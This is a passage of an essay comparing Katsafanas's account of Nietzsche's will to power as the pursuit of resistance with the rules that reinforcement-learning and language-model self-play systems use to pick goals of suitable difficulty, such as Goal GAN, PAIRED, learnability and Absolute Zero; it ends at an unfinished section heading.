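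A 2024 meta-analysis by Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld combined 170 studies in which 4,670 participants performed 358 different tasks and rated their effort and frustration on a standard questionnaire. The more mental effort a task took, the more unpleasant people found it. The association was strong and held across very different kinds of tasks and participants.

This result is less damaging to Katsafanas than it may seem, because Nietzsche himself counted striving as unpleasant. Katsafanas adds that Nietzsche recognised two kinds of happiness, one in comfort and freedom from obstacles, the other in overcoming them. A runner who hates the last mile can still be glad that she ran it. But the finding makes the evidence from choices more important, because people who dislike effort and also avoid it don't seem to be seeking it.

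In his article, Katsafanas makes a similar observation about avoidance when he asks what would happen to people who had no higher values, values so demanding that their holders won't trade them off against anything else. Suppose such a person thinks that watching television and struggling to write a good novel are equally worthwhile. Katsafanas says that she has reason to choose television, because it is easier, and that over time people like her would drift towards undemanding goals. Yet if every action aims at resistance, and this aim gives reasons, the novel's difficulty should give her more reason to choose it when the two goals are otherwise equal.

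His explanation is that the drift frustrates an aim these people still have. That is coherent, since people can fail to pursue their aims well, like a student who means to work but spends the morning tidying. But we can usually point to evidence that the student means to work, such as the books she has bought and her guilt about the tidying. It is much harder to say what would show that someone who drifts contentedly towards the television also wants resistance.

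### Glasses, coffee and iced tea

Huddleston tests the thesis against an ordinary day. He is very short-sighted and leaves his glasses in the same place every night so that he can find them in the morning. A child on an Easter egg hunt wants the eggs to be hidden, but Huddleston doesn't want to hunt for his glasses. When he makes coffee, he doesn't hope to find the machine broken. Over coffee he reads *The Guardian* because he values intelligent reporting, which happens to take more effort to read than a tabloid. Later he may use a rowing machine, where he turns up the resistance on purpose, or play squash, where he wants an opponent at least as good as he is.

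During the day, the same person sometimes wants difficulty and sometimes arranges to avoid it. We can often tell which by imagining that the resistance disappears. If a squash player's opponent stops returning the ball, she loses what she came for, but someone whose coffee machine works faultlessly loses nothing. We also don't aim at everything we have to go through to reach a goal. In another of Huddleston's examples, a pilot may have to fly through clouds to reach an airport without aiming at the clouds.

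Huddleston's hardest case for Katsafanas is someone sitting on a porch in the spring sunshine with a glass of iced tea. The person has to avoid dropping the glass, but it would be strange to call this part of the purpose. Huddleston adds that even if some small resistance accompanied every action, it might have nothing to do with what makes something an action. Every action also uses energy, but nobody concludes that people act in order to use it.

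Katsafanas considers a similar case, a person who lies on the couch watching a lowbrow sitcom, and gives two replies. The first is that even this involves resistance. Silk reports him as saying that the viewer has to follow the programme, support herself on the couch and resist competing desires. Robertson notes that Katsafanas also compares loafing with sleeping, which is slightly less demanding and isn't an action. This standard for resistance is so low that any intentional activity meets it.

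Silk asks us to imagine an even lazier viewer, who lies flat with her head at the perfect angle to the screen and is content to let her eyes close. A more basic objection is that people can meet resistance without aiming at it. Leffler (2016) points out in *The Foundations of Agency* that events that aren't actions also involve resistance, as when a shelf keeps a book from falling. He thinks the viewer finds any resistance at best an annoying distraction from the story.

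The first reply also weakens Katsafanas's use of the psychological evidence. That evidence suggests that people prefer challenges that are not too easy, and holding oneself up on a couch is about as easy as a challenge can be. Watching a sitcom remains a counterexample unless such efforts count as the resistance people seek, and if they do count, the studies of flow are about something else.

Katsafanas's second reply is the one he gives about moving a pen across a page, that an action that doesn't seem to seek resistance may belong to a larger one that does. Silk observes that this relies on a general principle, which he calls the aims transfer principle, and that the principle proves too much:

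1. If a larger action aims at resistance, every action that is part of it aims at resistance too.
2. Living one's life is a larger action that includes everything a person does.
3. Everyone aims at some resistance in the course of their life.
4. So every action of every person aims at resistance.

On this principle, someone who seeks resistance in a single game of squash also seeks it whenever they have a cup of coffee. Silk concludes that the principle may make Katsafanas's thesis trivial, since the thesis would then follow from the claim that people sometimes seek resistance, which almost nobody denies. The same form of argument would also show that every action aims at rest, because everyone seeks rest at some point.

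Katsafanas could object to step 2. A life isn't obviously an action, and he might count only larger actions that someone plans, such as writing a paper or training for a race. But step 1 fails for planned actions too. A runner who enters a hard race double-knots her laces so they won't come undone. The knot is part of her plan to run the race, and she ties it to remove a difficulty. Much preparation is like this, because people who want one kind of resistance usually try to remove the others.

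It is also unclear whether the larger action always aims at resistance in Katsafanas's sense. Huddleston accepts for the sake of argument that he needs his glasses to see, his coffee to function and a day off to be more effective afterwards. These look like ways of maintaining his capacities. "Power" can also mean capacity, but one can want to be capable without wanting obstacles. He also thinks that the more remote the connection between a small action and a later struggle, the less likely it is that the struggle is what makes it an action. He says that with enough ingenuity we could redescribe everything people do as a search for resistance, just as some undergraduates redescribe every kind act as selfish.

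Huddleston's own, more modest view is that people want both to achieve some goals and to meet resistance in pursuing them, and that a desire for power in a broad sense lies behind far more of what they do than we tend to think. The psychological evidence fits the first part reasonably well. That part helps explain why people climb mountains they could fly over and abandon games that have become too easy. It is also compatible with a strong preference for saving effort, because someone can take the lift to the gym and still want a hard workout.

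The stronger thesis is that people seek resistance in every action. More studies of climbers and chess players wouldn't establish it, and a single clear case of someone drinking iced tea for its own sake would refute it. Katsafanas could accept the case and say that no drive moves the tea drinker. He would then keep his claim that drive-motivated action seeks resistance, but he would have to give up the claim that drives motivate everything people do.

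## How do learning systems pick goals at the edge of their ability?

It is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they seek resistance. A learning system requires less interpretation, because an engineer has written its preference for difficult goals into the program as a formula. Formulas that favour goals at the edge of a system's ability can still score the same goal very differently. If a robot reaches a goal in one attempt out of ten, one formula gives that goal nearly its maximum score, while another gives it little more than a third of its maximum.

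In most of these systems, the policy receives a reward for reaching its current goal, however easy or hard it is. The goal generator selects for difficulty, guided by either its own reward or a fixed rule. To test whether this helps, researchers usually compare the system with one that picks its goals at random.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Random goals work badly when most goals are out of reach. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to any point in a U-shaped maze. The policy received a reward of 1 if the robot came close enough to its target in time, and 0 otherwise. When they drew the targets uniformly at random, the policy learned very poorly because it wasted too many attempts on targets that it, or any policy, couldn't reach, or that it couldn't reach yet. A reward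 for getting closer to the target didn't solve the problem, because the robot settled into standing still.

Their own method, Goal GAN, concentrates practice on goals that the policy reaches at least 10% and at most 90% of the time. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy practises on a batch of goals.
2. The algorithm works out the success rate for each goal and labels the goal suitable if the rate lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
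3. Two neural networks train on these labels. The discriminator learns to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones, and the generator learns to output goals that the discriminator accepts.
4. The generator supplies two thirds of the next batch. The rest comes from a store of old goals, so that the policy doesn't forget how to reach them.

The generator learns only to produce targets that the discriminator accepts, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching a target and nothing for attempting a hard one. As the robot improved, the targets moved further into the maze, and the robot learned faster than it did with random targets. In a simpler maze with several paths, the average success rate over all reachable targets rose from 1.4% in the first round to 98% in the hundredth.

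The method doesn't need to be precise. Only about a fifth of the goals that the four-legged robot practised on were in the intended range. Florensa and colleagues also got much the same results with any lower limit under 0.25 and any upper limit over 0.75. Their experiments therefore support avoiding goals that are extremely easy or extremely hard, but they don't identify a best difficulty in between.

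### Goals on which performance is changing

A success rate shows how well a system does now, but not whether practice is making any difference. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, therefore selected goals by learning progress. Their simulated robot arm faced two cubes and had four kinds of goal: moving its gripper to a point, pushing a cube across the table, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. In about a tenth of its attempts, the program tested its own skill on a random goal. For each kind of goal, it then compared the share of successes in the latest batch of tests with the share in the batch before:

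$$LP = C_{\text{latest}} - C_{\text{previous}}$$

The program picked which kind of goal to practise next with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{|LP_1| + \dots + |LP_N|}$$

where *N* is the number of kinds of goal and ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how often the program ignores learning progress and picks at random. Suppose ε is 0.2, and the arm's success rate has recently risen by 0.3 at pushing and by 0.1 at placing, but hasn't changed at reaching or stacking. The program then practises pushing 65% of the time, placing 25% of the time, and reaching and stacking 5% each. Without those occasional random choices, it would never find out that stacking had become learnable.

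The formula uses the size of the change and ignores its direction, so a declining skill also gets more practice. If the success rate at reaching now fell by 0.4, reaching would take up 45% of the arm's practice. In one run, the arm mastered placing cubes and later became worse at it, and the program returned to practising that skill.

The program gets no reward for selecting goals well, because its selection rule is fixed. The policy receives a reward of 0 when the arm satisfies its goal and −1 when it doesn't, however difficult the goal is.

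To measure the benefit of the rule, Colas and colleagues compared the program with an otherwise identical one that chose kinds of goal at random. Partway through training, they shifted the perceived position of one cube, which ruined the arm's ability to push it. The program that followed learning progress took 43,000 episodes to recover 95% of its earlier performance, while the random one took 78,000. They also added goals the arm could never achieve, such as pushing a cube that moved out of reach. The advantage over random selection grew as the number of impossible kinds of goal rose from zero to four to seven. With four achievable kinds and seven impossible ones, a random program spends only four elevenths of its practice on goals it can learn.

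Because the rule relies on results from many past tests, the program kept practising some skills after the arm had mastered them and was slow to detect new ones that had become learnable. The choice of measure also matters. Colas and colleagues mention earlier work that calculated progress from errors in a system's own predictions of reward, and that version did no better than choosing goals at random.

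### Opponents that set the tasks

Goal-setting can also be a job with its own reward. In the scheme that Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, two programs called Alice and Bob take turns controlling the same simulated body. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or, after the simulator has reset, repeat it. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

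$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B$$

where γ is a scaling constant rather than the discount factor. If Bob fails, the algorithm counts all the remaining time as Bob's.

Suppose an episode lasts at most 80 steps and γ is 1. If Alice sets a task in 10 steps and Bob needs 30, Alice earns 20. If Bob fails, the algorithm sets $t_B$ to 70 and Alice earns 60. If Alice takes 35 steps to set a task and Bob fails, she earns only 10. Alice therefore does best with the quickest task that Bob can't complete. She also has to perform each task before setting it, which rules out impossible tasks as long as the simulator can reset or the actions are reversible.

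Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared the trained Alice with a version that acted at random. In a corridor with 25 positions, the random Alice helped Bob at first but eventually held Bob back, because Bob never practised long walks. In a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, the random Alice never used more than one object in an episode. The trained Alice began with one object and moved on to two and then three, and Bob learned to reach a flag in the maze much faster. These comparisons count only the episodes in which Bob practised the final task, not the self-play, so they overstate the reduction in training wherever simulation takes a lot of time or computation.

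Florensa and colleagues adapted the scheme to their four-legged robot and found that it learned more slowly than Goal GAN, even without counting Alice's training. They also argued that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this analysis assumed a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which is unlikely in practice.

They also argue that in a finite world without random events, training can stabilize only when Bob takes the fastest route between any two states. Bob then has nothing left to learn, and no task earns Alice a reward because Bob completes every one at least as quickly as Alice does.

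Alice's reward subtracts the time Alice spends, which keeps the tasks manageable. A task-setter rewarded more whenever the learner did worse would have no such limit. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a program to design mazes by choosing the starting point, the goal and the obstacles. When its reward was the negative of the learner's, it had an incentive to wall off the goal completely. In another experiment, a designer could apply forces to the joints of a hopping robot. After the researchers lifted the limits on these forces, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

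Their remedy, which they call PAIRED, adds a second learner. The first learner is the protagonist and the second, which trains alongside it in the same mazes, is the antagonist. The designer's reward is the regret:

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

Here *U* is the total reward a learner collects in the maze. If neither learner can reach the goal, both collect 0 and the designer earns nothing. The designer also earns nothing from a trivial maze, because both learners succeed. If the antagonist collects 0.9 and the protagonist 0.2, the designer earns 0.7. The antagonist receives the same reward as the designer, and the protagonist receives the negative of that reward. If quicker solutions earn more, the designer does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

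Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists in mazes that people had designed. In Labyrinth, protagonists trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, learners trained with the purely hostile designer in 10%, and learners trained in random mazes in none. In Maze, PAIRED protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials and the other learners in none. The choice of training mazes mattered mainly for hard problems, since learners trained in random mazes did about as well on the easiest tests.

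### Learnability

Regret measures the gap between the learner and the best possible agent, which engineers rarely have. PAIRED uses the antagonist as a substitute, and many later methods estimate regret from the learner's own record. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked two popular estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, sorted by how often the robot succeeded. One estimate did not correlate with learnability, and the other correlated only weakly. Methods meant to find the edge of the robot's ability were therefore spending much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

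Rutherford and colleagues proposed to score each level by learnability directly:

$$\text{learnability} = p\,(1-p)$$

If the robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal, *p* is the chance that an attempt gives it a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* is the most its success rate can still rise. The product, *p*(1 − *p*), is therefore a rough estimate of how much practice will improve its success rate. It is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.09 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when the robot always fails or always succeeds. Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier derived the formula for two simple learning settings, in which practising the task with the highest *p*(1 − *p*) gives the greatest expected improvement at each step. In other settings it is a heuristic.

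Their system has no trained generator. By default, it tries the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of kept levels and new random ones. After 50 rounds of training, it repeats the search. The policy gets its reward for reaching the goal, as before.

With a single robot, all the methods, including training on purely random levels, had similar average success rates over 10,000 random solvable levels. But selecting levels by learnability improved results on the levels where each method did worst, which made the robot more reliable. With several robots on the same map, the older regret-based methods did not beat training on random levels, and selection by learnability clearly outperformed them.

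Rutherford and colleagues also tried scoring levels by difficulty alone, 1 − *p*. This performed poorly when they allowed any level, because impossible levels got the highest scores. But when they first removed the impossible levels, difficulty alone did about as well as learnability. In their single-robot experiment, then, the factor *p* was useful mainly because it screened out impossible levels.

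### Language models that write their own problems

The goals in these earlier systems were places to reach, cubes to move or levels of a simulator. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that apply similar rules to language models writing their own problems.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model in two roles, as a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. Each problem concerns a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. Depending on the problem, the solver has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write the program from a short description and examples of inputs and outputs.

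A round of training for the first two kinds of problem runs as follows:

1. The proposer receives a few earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one.
2. A Python interpreter runs the proposed program. The system rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the problem.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and the system calculates the share of correct answers, $\hat p$.
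4. The proposer receives a reward based on $\hat p$.
5. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones.
6. The training algorithm updates the model using both rewards.

The proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat p = 0 \text{ or } \hat p = 1 \\ 1 - \hat p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues depart from the usual division of labour by using one model as both proposer and solver. The reward for choosing hard problems and the reward for solving them therefore change the same network. The loop needs almost nothing to start, and the only example they gave it was a program that returns its input unchanged.

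The proposer's reward is described as favouring problems of moderate difficulty, but among problems the solver sometimes solves, the formula always gives a higher reward for harder ones. If the solver makes eight attempts, a problem it gets right four times earns the proposer 0.5, and one it gets right only once earns 0.875.

What restrains the proposer is the risk that every attempt fails. Suppose the solver's true success rate on a problem is *p* and it makes *n* independent attempts. The proposer's expected reward is then

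$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

The first term grows with difficulty. The second is the probability that the solver fails every time, in which case the proposer gets nothing. With two attempts, the expression simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*), which is learnability, and the best problem is one that the solver gets right half the time. With eight attempts, the best problem is one it gets right about 26% of the time, and this rate keeps falling as *n* grows. The best difficulty therefore depends on how many attempts the engineers can run.

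Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard sets of coding and mathematics problems. A model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which already specialised in code, improved from an average of 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had trained only on programs. The best earlier model in their comparison, trained on 57,000 curated examples, scored 48.6. Within the same family, larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion. A model from another family, Llama, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when it was trained by a method that used existing mathematics problems.

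These results show that a model can improve a good deal by practising on problems it has written itself. They don't show how much the proposer's reward contributed, because the comparison models either had no such training or trained on human data. To test this, Zhao and colleagues also trained a version in which only the solver learned. It performed moderately worse overall, and they concluded that training the proposer helps but may not be the most critical part of the method.

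R-Zero, a system by Huang and colleagues, uses two models that train in alternation. A challenger writes questions and a solver practises on them. The challenger's reward doesn't depend on whether the solver is right, only on how far its answers agree with one another. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which extends R-Zero to questions about images, gives a formula that comes to

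$$r = 1 - 2\,\left|\,m - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|$$

where *m* is the probability that the solver gives its most likely answer. If five out of ten answers agree and the rest are scattered, *m* is about a half and the challenger receives the full reward of 1. If seven agree it receives 0.6, and if all ten agree it receives nothing.

When the solver's most common answer is correct, this reward is highest for questions that the solver gets right half the time. But if five of the ten answers agree on the same wrong number, the challenger still receives the full reward. If all ten agree on a wrong number, it receives nothing, although the solver might learn a lot from the question. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because the interpreter supplies the correct answer, but it can do so only for problems that a program can check.

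*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* makes a related criticism. It aims to train a model to use software tools when answering questions about images, and uncertainty is a poor guide for this. A question can be hard for reasons unrelated to the skill one wants to train. For example, a solver may be confused by a question that doesn't call for a tool, and practising on it wouldn't improve its use of tools.

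*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding the question-writer when several solvers disagree, which could detect some questions that R-Zero's formula misses. Suppose one solver always answers 12 to a question and another always answers 15. Neither is uncertain, so R-Zero's formula would give no reward for either, yet at least one must be wrong. But solvers that reason well could also disagree because a question is ambiguous, so disagreement doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn.

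*G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended generation, where an interpreter usually can't check the answer. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver.

Learning progress is harder to use with language models, because measuring it takes repeated tests of the same goal. CURIOUS had to test only a few kinds of goal. With 10,000 separate goals and 20 tests each, a system would need 200,000 attempts to estimate its progress on each goal once, and its abilities would have changed in the meantime. Researchers could sort the goals into a few categories by hand, but then the system would rely on their opinion of which goals belong together.

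*MAGELLAN* (2025) instead has a language-model agent predict its own learning progress. An added component uses the model's knowledge of language to learn which goals are related. If the agent has been improving at one goal, the component can raise its estimate for similar goals that the agent has hardly tried. The agent uses these estimates to decide what to practise, and in the reported experiments it mastered every goal in a large set. The approach depends on how often goals with similar descriptions require similar skills. "Stack three blocks" and "stack thirty blocks" differ by one word, but progress on the first is weak evidence of progress on the second, and the component has to learn this from the agent's results.

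### Chance outcomes

Avoiding impossible goals is relatively easy, since a rule only has to ignore goals at which the system never succeeds. Goals that depend on chance are harder to avoid. Suppose the block-stacking robot could also set itself the goal of making a tossed coin land heads. It would succeed half the time, and practice would not change that.

The table shows how the rules would score this goal and three others. The robot has only five blocks, so a tower of six is impossible.

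| Rule | Six-block tower (never succeeds) | Two-block tower (always succeeds) | Three-block tower (succeeds half the time and improving) | Coin lands heads (succeeds half the time, never improves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty alone, 1 − *p* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal GAN | unsuitable | unsuitable | suitable | suitable |
| Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Absolute Zero's proposer reward | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
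| Absolute learning progress | 0 | 0 | above 0 | 0 |

Any rule based only on the current success rate must give the coin and the three-block tower the same score. Learnability gives the coin the highest possible score. The score for three-block towers will fall as the robot masters them, but the coin's never will, so the coin would take up more and more of the robot's practice.

Learning progress distinguishes the two in theory, but a system has to estimate it from a limited number of tests. If each batch contains ten coin tosses, the share of heads will differ by about 0.18 on average from one batch to the next. A formula like the one in CURIOUS uses the absolute value of the change, so these chance differences never cancel out. The coin would look like a goal on which the robot is always either improving or forgetting. Batches of a hundred tosses would reduce the average difference to about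 0.06, but the system would be slower to detect real changes. The impossible goals in the CURIOUS experiments don't test this, because the arm was bound to fail at them.

Regret has a similar weakness. Neither learner in PAIRED can guess a coin toss better than the other, so the true regret is zero. But to reduce noise, the system estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average result from the antagonist's best. Over several tosses, the antagonist will almost certainly guess right at least once, while the protagonist will be right about half the time. The designer would then receive a reward of about 0.5 for a task at which neither learner can improve.

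Missing information can have the same effect as chance. According to Rutherford and colleagues, earlier work by Beukman and colleagues found that training can stagnate because even exact regret doesn't always correspond to learnability. Suppose, for example, that the goal is behind one of two identical doors and the robot can try only one. The best agent for that level goes straight to the correct door, but the robot can't see through the doors and has to guess. Its regret stays high however long it trains, so a designer who followed regret would keep training it on that level.

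Most of this research assumes the problem away. Florensa and colleagues assume that if a robot can reach a goal, some policy can reach it reliably. Sukhbaatar and colleagues assume a world without random events when they argue that Bob will learn the fastest routes. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. For continuous rewards, they suggest using the variance in reward across repeated attempts at a level, but a game of pure luck would also score well on that measure.

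These assumptions are reasonable for a robot in a simulated maze, where engineers control what can happen. They are harder to justify for a system that can set itself almost any goal it can describe. Absolute Zero does check for randomness, by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. Zhao and colleagues introduced this check because random programs make answers hard to verify, but it also removes many problems that depend on luck. On its own, the check is incomplete, because a program that outputs a random 0 or 1 would pass it half the time.

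A deterministic program can also force the solver to guess. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles a long number in thousands of steps and returns whether the result is odd or even. Its output is always the same for the same input, so it passes the check. But a solver that can't carry out the calculation will be right about half the time, so the proposer will get a reward of about 0.5 for each such problem, even if the solver never improves with practice.

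## Is picking learnable goals the same as seeking resistance?

A solver that guesses "odd" instead of working out the answer has overcome no resistance, even when the guess is right, but a rule based on success rates still counts it as a success. Whether using such a rule amounts to seeking resistance therefore depends on which goals the rule selects.

### Five goals

Suppose the block-stacking robot has five blocks and, after training for some time, can choose among the goals in the table. The last column uses the proposer's reward from Absolute Zero.

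| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Learnability | Learning progress | 1 − *p*, if sometimes reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Two-block tower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Three-block tower | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C. Tossed coin lands heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D. Five-block tower | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| E. Six-block tower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

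Learnability picks the coin, learning progress picks the three-block tower, and the last rule picks the five-block tower.

Katsafanas gives no formula for his aim. The following one is a reconstruction for the sake of this comparison, and he might reject it. Since his aim combines meeting resistance with overcoming it, we can multiply the two:

$$\text{score} = R \times p$$

Here *R* is the resistance a goal offers this particular agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the chance that the agent overcomes it. Resistance that always defeats the agent then counts for nothing. This agrees with Katsafanas's example, in *The Problem of Normative Authority in Kant, Hegel, and Nietzsche*, of a marathon runner who wants the race to be hard but doesn't want to collapse after five miles.

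If we measure resistance by the failure rate, 1 − *p*, the score becomes *p*(1 − *p*), which is learnability. So in one sense, picking learnable goals is seeking resistance. This sense fits another of Katsafanas's examples, the chess player who looks for opponents at or slightly above her own level. Under the standard rating system, a player can expect half the points against an equal and about 36% against someone rated 100 higher. Learnability is 0.25, its maximum, in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

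The coin shows what is wrong with measuring resistance this way. The robot fails half the time, but it can't affect how the coin lands, so it has nothing to overcome. A gambler may feel triumphant when the coin comes up heads, but she didn't bring that about. If we set *R* to 0 for the coin, its score falls to 0, and the three-block and five-block towers tie at 0.09.

The tie depends on treating every attempt as a separate undertaking. A climber may fall off a route twenty times and regard the successful attempt as the end of one long effort. Suppose the robot can try a goal up to *n* times, and its success rate stays the same in the meantime. The chance that it succeeds at least once is $1 - (1-p)^n$, so the score becomes

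$$(1-p)\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] = (1-p) - (1-p)^{n+1}$$

With 22 attempts, the five-block tower scores 0.81 and the three-block tower 0.10. The formula also equals the expected reward of Absolute Zero's proposer when the solver makes *n* + 1 attempts. Zhao and colleagues chose their reward to get useful training problems, not to model a love of difficulty. Still, this rule matches Katsafanas's aim better than the other two do if the agent persists and its failures reflect resistance.

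On this reconstruction, Katsafanas's aim rules out the coin and the impossible tower, and favours D over B if the robot can keep trying. His example of a runner supports this reading, because she chooses a distance she can manage only with great difficulty.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this preference. First, Katsafanas says that the will to power has only a minor influence on most actions and matters because it is always present, so someone with this aim might easily choose the three-block tower because a friend needed one. Second, a goal generator often has no criterion except its score.

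The other reason is that he follows the Nietzsche scholar John Richardson in treating the will to power as a claim about how people will, not about what they will. A person who had to build a two-block tower could make the task interesting by closing her eyes. The robot's policy, by contrast, gets no extra reward for using a difficult method, and the discount factor makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the easiest way of reaching whatever hard goal the generator has picked.

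### Growth and overcoming

A learning-progress rule picks the three-block tower because the robot's success rate has risen most there. If we measured progress as a ratio, the rule would pick the five-block tower, where the rate has doubled. Either way, the rule rewards improvement, and a person can meet a lot of resistance without improving.

Suppose a runner has finished thirty marathons and her times levelled off years ago. Her success rate is still 1.00, so all three rules score the marathon at zero, as they do the two-block tower. Yet she still has to run through pain and fatigue in the last few miles, which is the kind of struggle Katsafanas describes. As she gets older, the race will become harder and her times will get worse, so she will meet more resistance while making negative progress. Because *p* is 1, her score in the reconstructed formula is *R*, which may well exceed the score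 of anything in the table.

Progress can also come with hardly any resistance. Someone who has never been able to open a certain kind of jar may learn that it opens easily after a minute under the hot tap. Her success rate rises from 0 to 1 with hardly any effort, a larger gain than any in the table. The trick also removes the resistance from every jar she opens afterwards.

Nietzsche's notes don't clearly favour overcoming over growth. In one, which Katsafanas quotes to show that every action aims at power, Nietzsche equates having purposes with willing to be stronger and willing to grow. In another, he says that living things do all they can to become more, not to preserve themselves. Taken literally, both notes are about growth, which learning progress would capture better than any measure of resistance. Katsafanas reads them alongside other notes, in which the will is never satisfied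 without opponents, and concludes that perpetual striving and the search for resistance belong to a single aim. But the examples of the veteran runner and the person with the jar suggest that someone could want to grow or to overcome resistance without wanting both.

Siemens finds active power entirely separated from resistance in notes Nietzsche wrote about mechanics. Nietzsche argues there that pushing can't be the most basic fact about nature, because something must hold together before it can push. He attributes this cohesion to forces that order, integrate and connect. His argument is about atoms, so it applies only loosely to learning, but learning often consists of combining existing skills. A robot that can grasp and lift may learn to do both in one smooth movement, and the learning-progress rule will reward the improvement whether or not the robot had trouble achieving it.

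Katsafanas's treatment of complacency does not distinguish overcoming resistance from growth. He says complacency conflicts with the will to power, and describes a complacent person as someone who thinks it good to be content with what she has and not to seek further accomplishments. The veteran runner could fit this description, if all she wants is to run the same race again next year. But Katsafanas says the conflict comes from judging that there is reason not to confront challenges, and she does not judge that. She is pursuing the aim well if it is overcoming, but has stopped pursuing it if it is growth. His definition commits him to overcoming as the aim, so he should say that her contentment is no fault.

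If a system had learned everything it could from its environment, a pure learning-progress rule would score all its goals at zero and give it no basis for choosing among them. Under Katsafanas's aim of overcoming resistance, the system would still prefer the hard goals, provided that some were still hard for it.

### Measuring resistance

It isn't obvious what "hard" would mean for a robot that never fails. Ferrero raised a more general form of this problem in his review. If Katsafanas wants people to prefer the values that bring them the most resistance, he needs a way to measure resistance and compare it across activities, times and agents.

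Katsafanas can avoid the problem in some cases. He denies that people should simply maximise resistance, and he can see without measuring anything that a person who values avoiding challenges is at odds with an aim of meeting them. But he does need a comparison to answer the worry that murder might be an excellent source of resistance. He says that artistic and intellectual work can produce just as much, and Ferrero points out that he gives no argument for this. A goal generator has to make similar comparisons throughout training, and it does so using success rates.

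Success rates partly answer Ferrero. They put all goals on one scale, so a program can compare stacking with pushing. They are also relative to the agent, as resistance is in Katsafanas's sense. The three-block tower, for example, was harder for the robot when it succeeded 60% of the time than it is now. Success rates can also be compared between agents. A chess game between two beginners and one between two grandmasters are both even contests, although a grandmaster would find the beginners' game trivial.

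However, a success rate depends on how someone defines success. If the veteran runner's goal is to finish, her rate is 1.00. If her goal is to finish in under three and a half hours, it might be 0.30, though she runs the same course with the same effort. For the robot, engineers decide how precisely the blocks must line up and how long an attempt can last, and changing either one changes how difficult the goals appear. Success rates are much harder to compare between running a marathon and writing a novel, because nobody has settled what counts as one attempt at a novel.

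Success rates also omit how much time or energy an attempt takes. An agent may succeed in half its attempts at both a ten-second puzzle and a month-long expedition. Engineers could add time or energy to the score, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues did with time when they rewarded Alice for tasks that took Bob longer. That would distinguish the marathon from the two-block tower. But time is not the same as resistance either, since someone who waits an hour for a train may have nothing to overcome.

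A better measure might be the difference that effort makes. We could compare an agent's success rate when it tries hard with its rate when it hardly tries:

$$p_{\text{high effort}} - p_{\text{low effort}}$$

The coin scores 0 because trying harder doesn't help, and so does the six-block tower, which the robot can't build however hard it tries. The two-block tower scores close to 0 if the robot can build it without much effort, while the marathon scores close to 1, because a runner who hardly tries won't finish. Since this quantity covers both meeting resistance and overcoming it, it would replace the whole product *R* × *p*. For a language model, researchers could vary effort by limiting how much reasoning the model produces before it answers.

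This measure changes the result for the towers, because the five-block tower can score no more than 0.10, since the robot usually fails however hard it tries, while the three-block tower could score much more. Katsafanas doesn't say whether his aim depends more on the size of the obstacle or on how much the agent's efforts achieve. The measure also requires a common scale of effort, so part of Ferrero's problem returns. We would have to decide how much concentration at a desk equals a given amount of running. And if a robot's policy performs the same calculation at every step, the distinction between more and less effort may not apply to it.

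### Three senses of power

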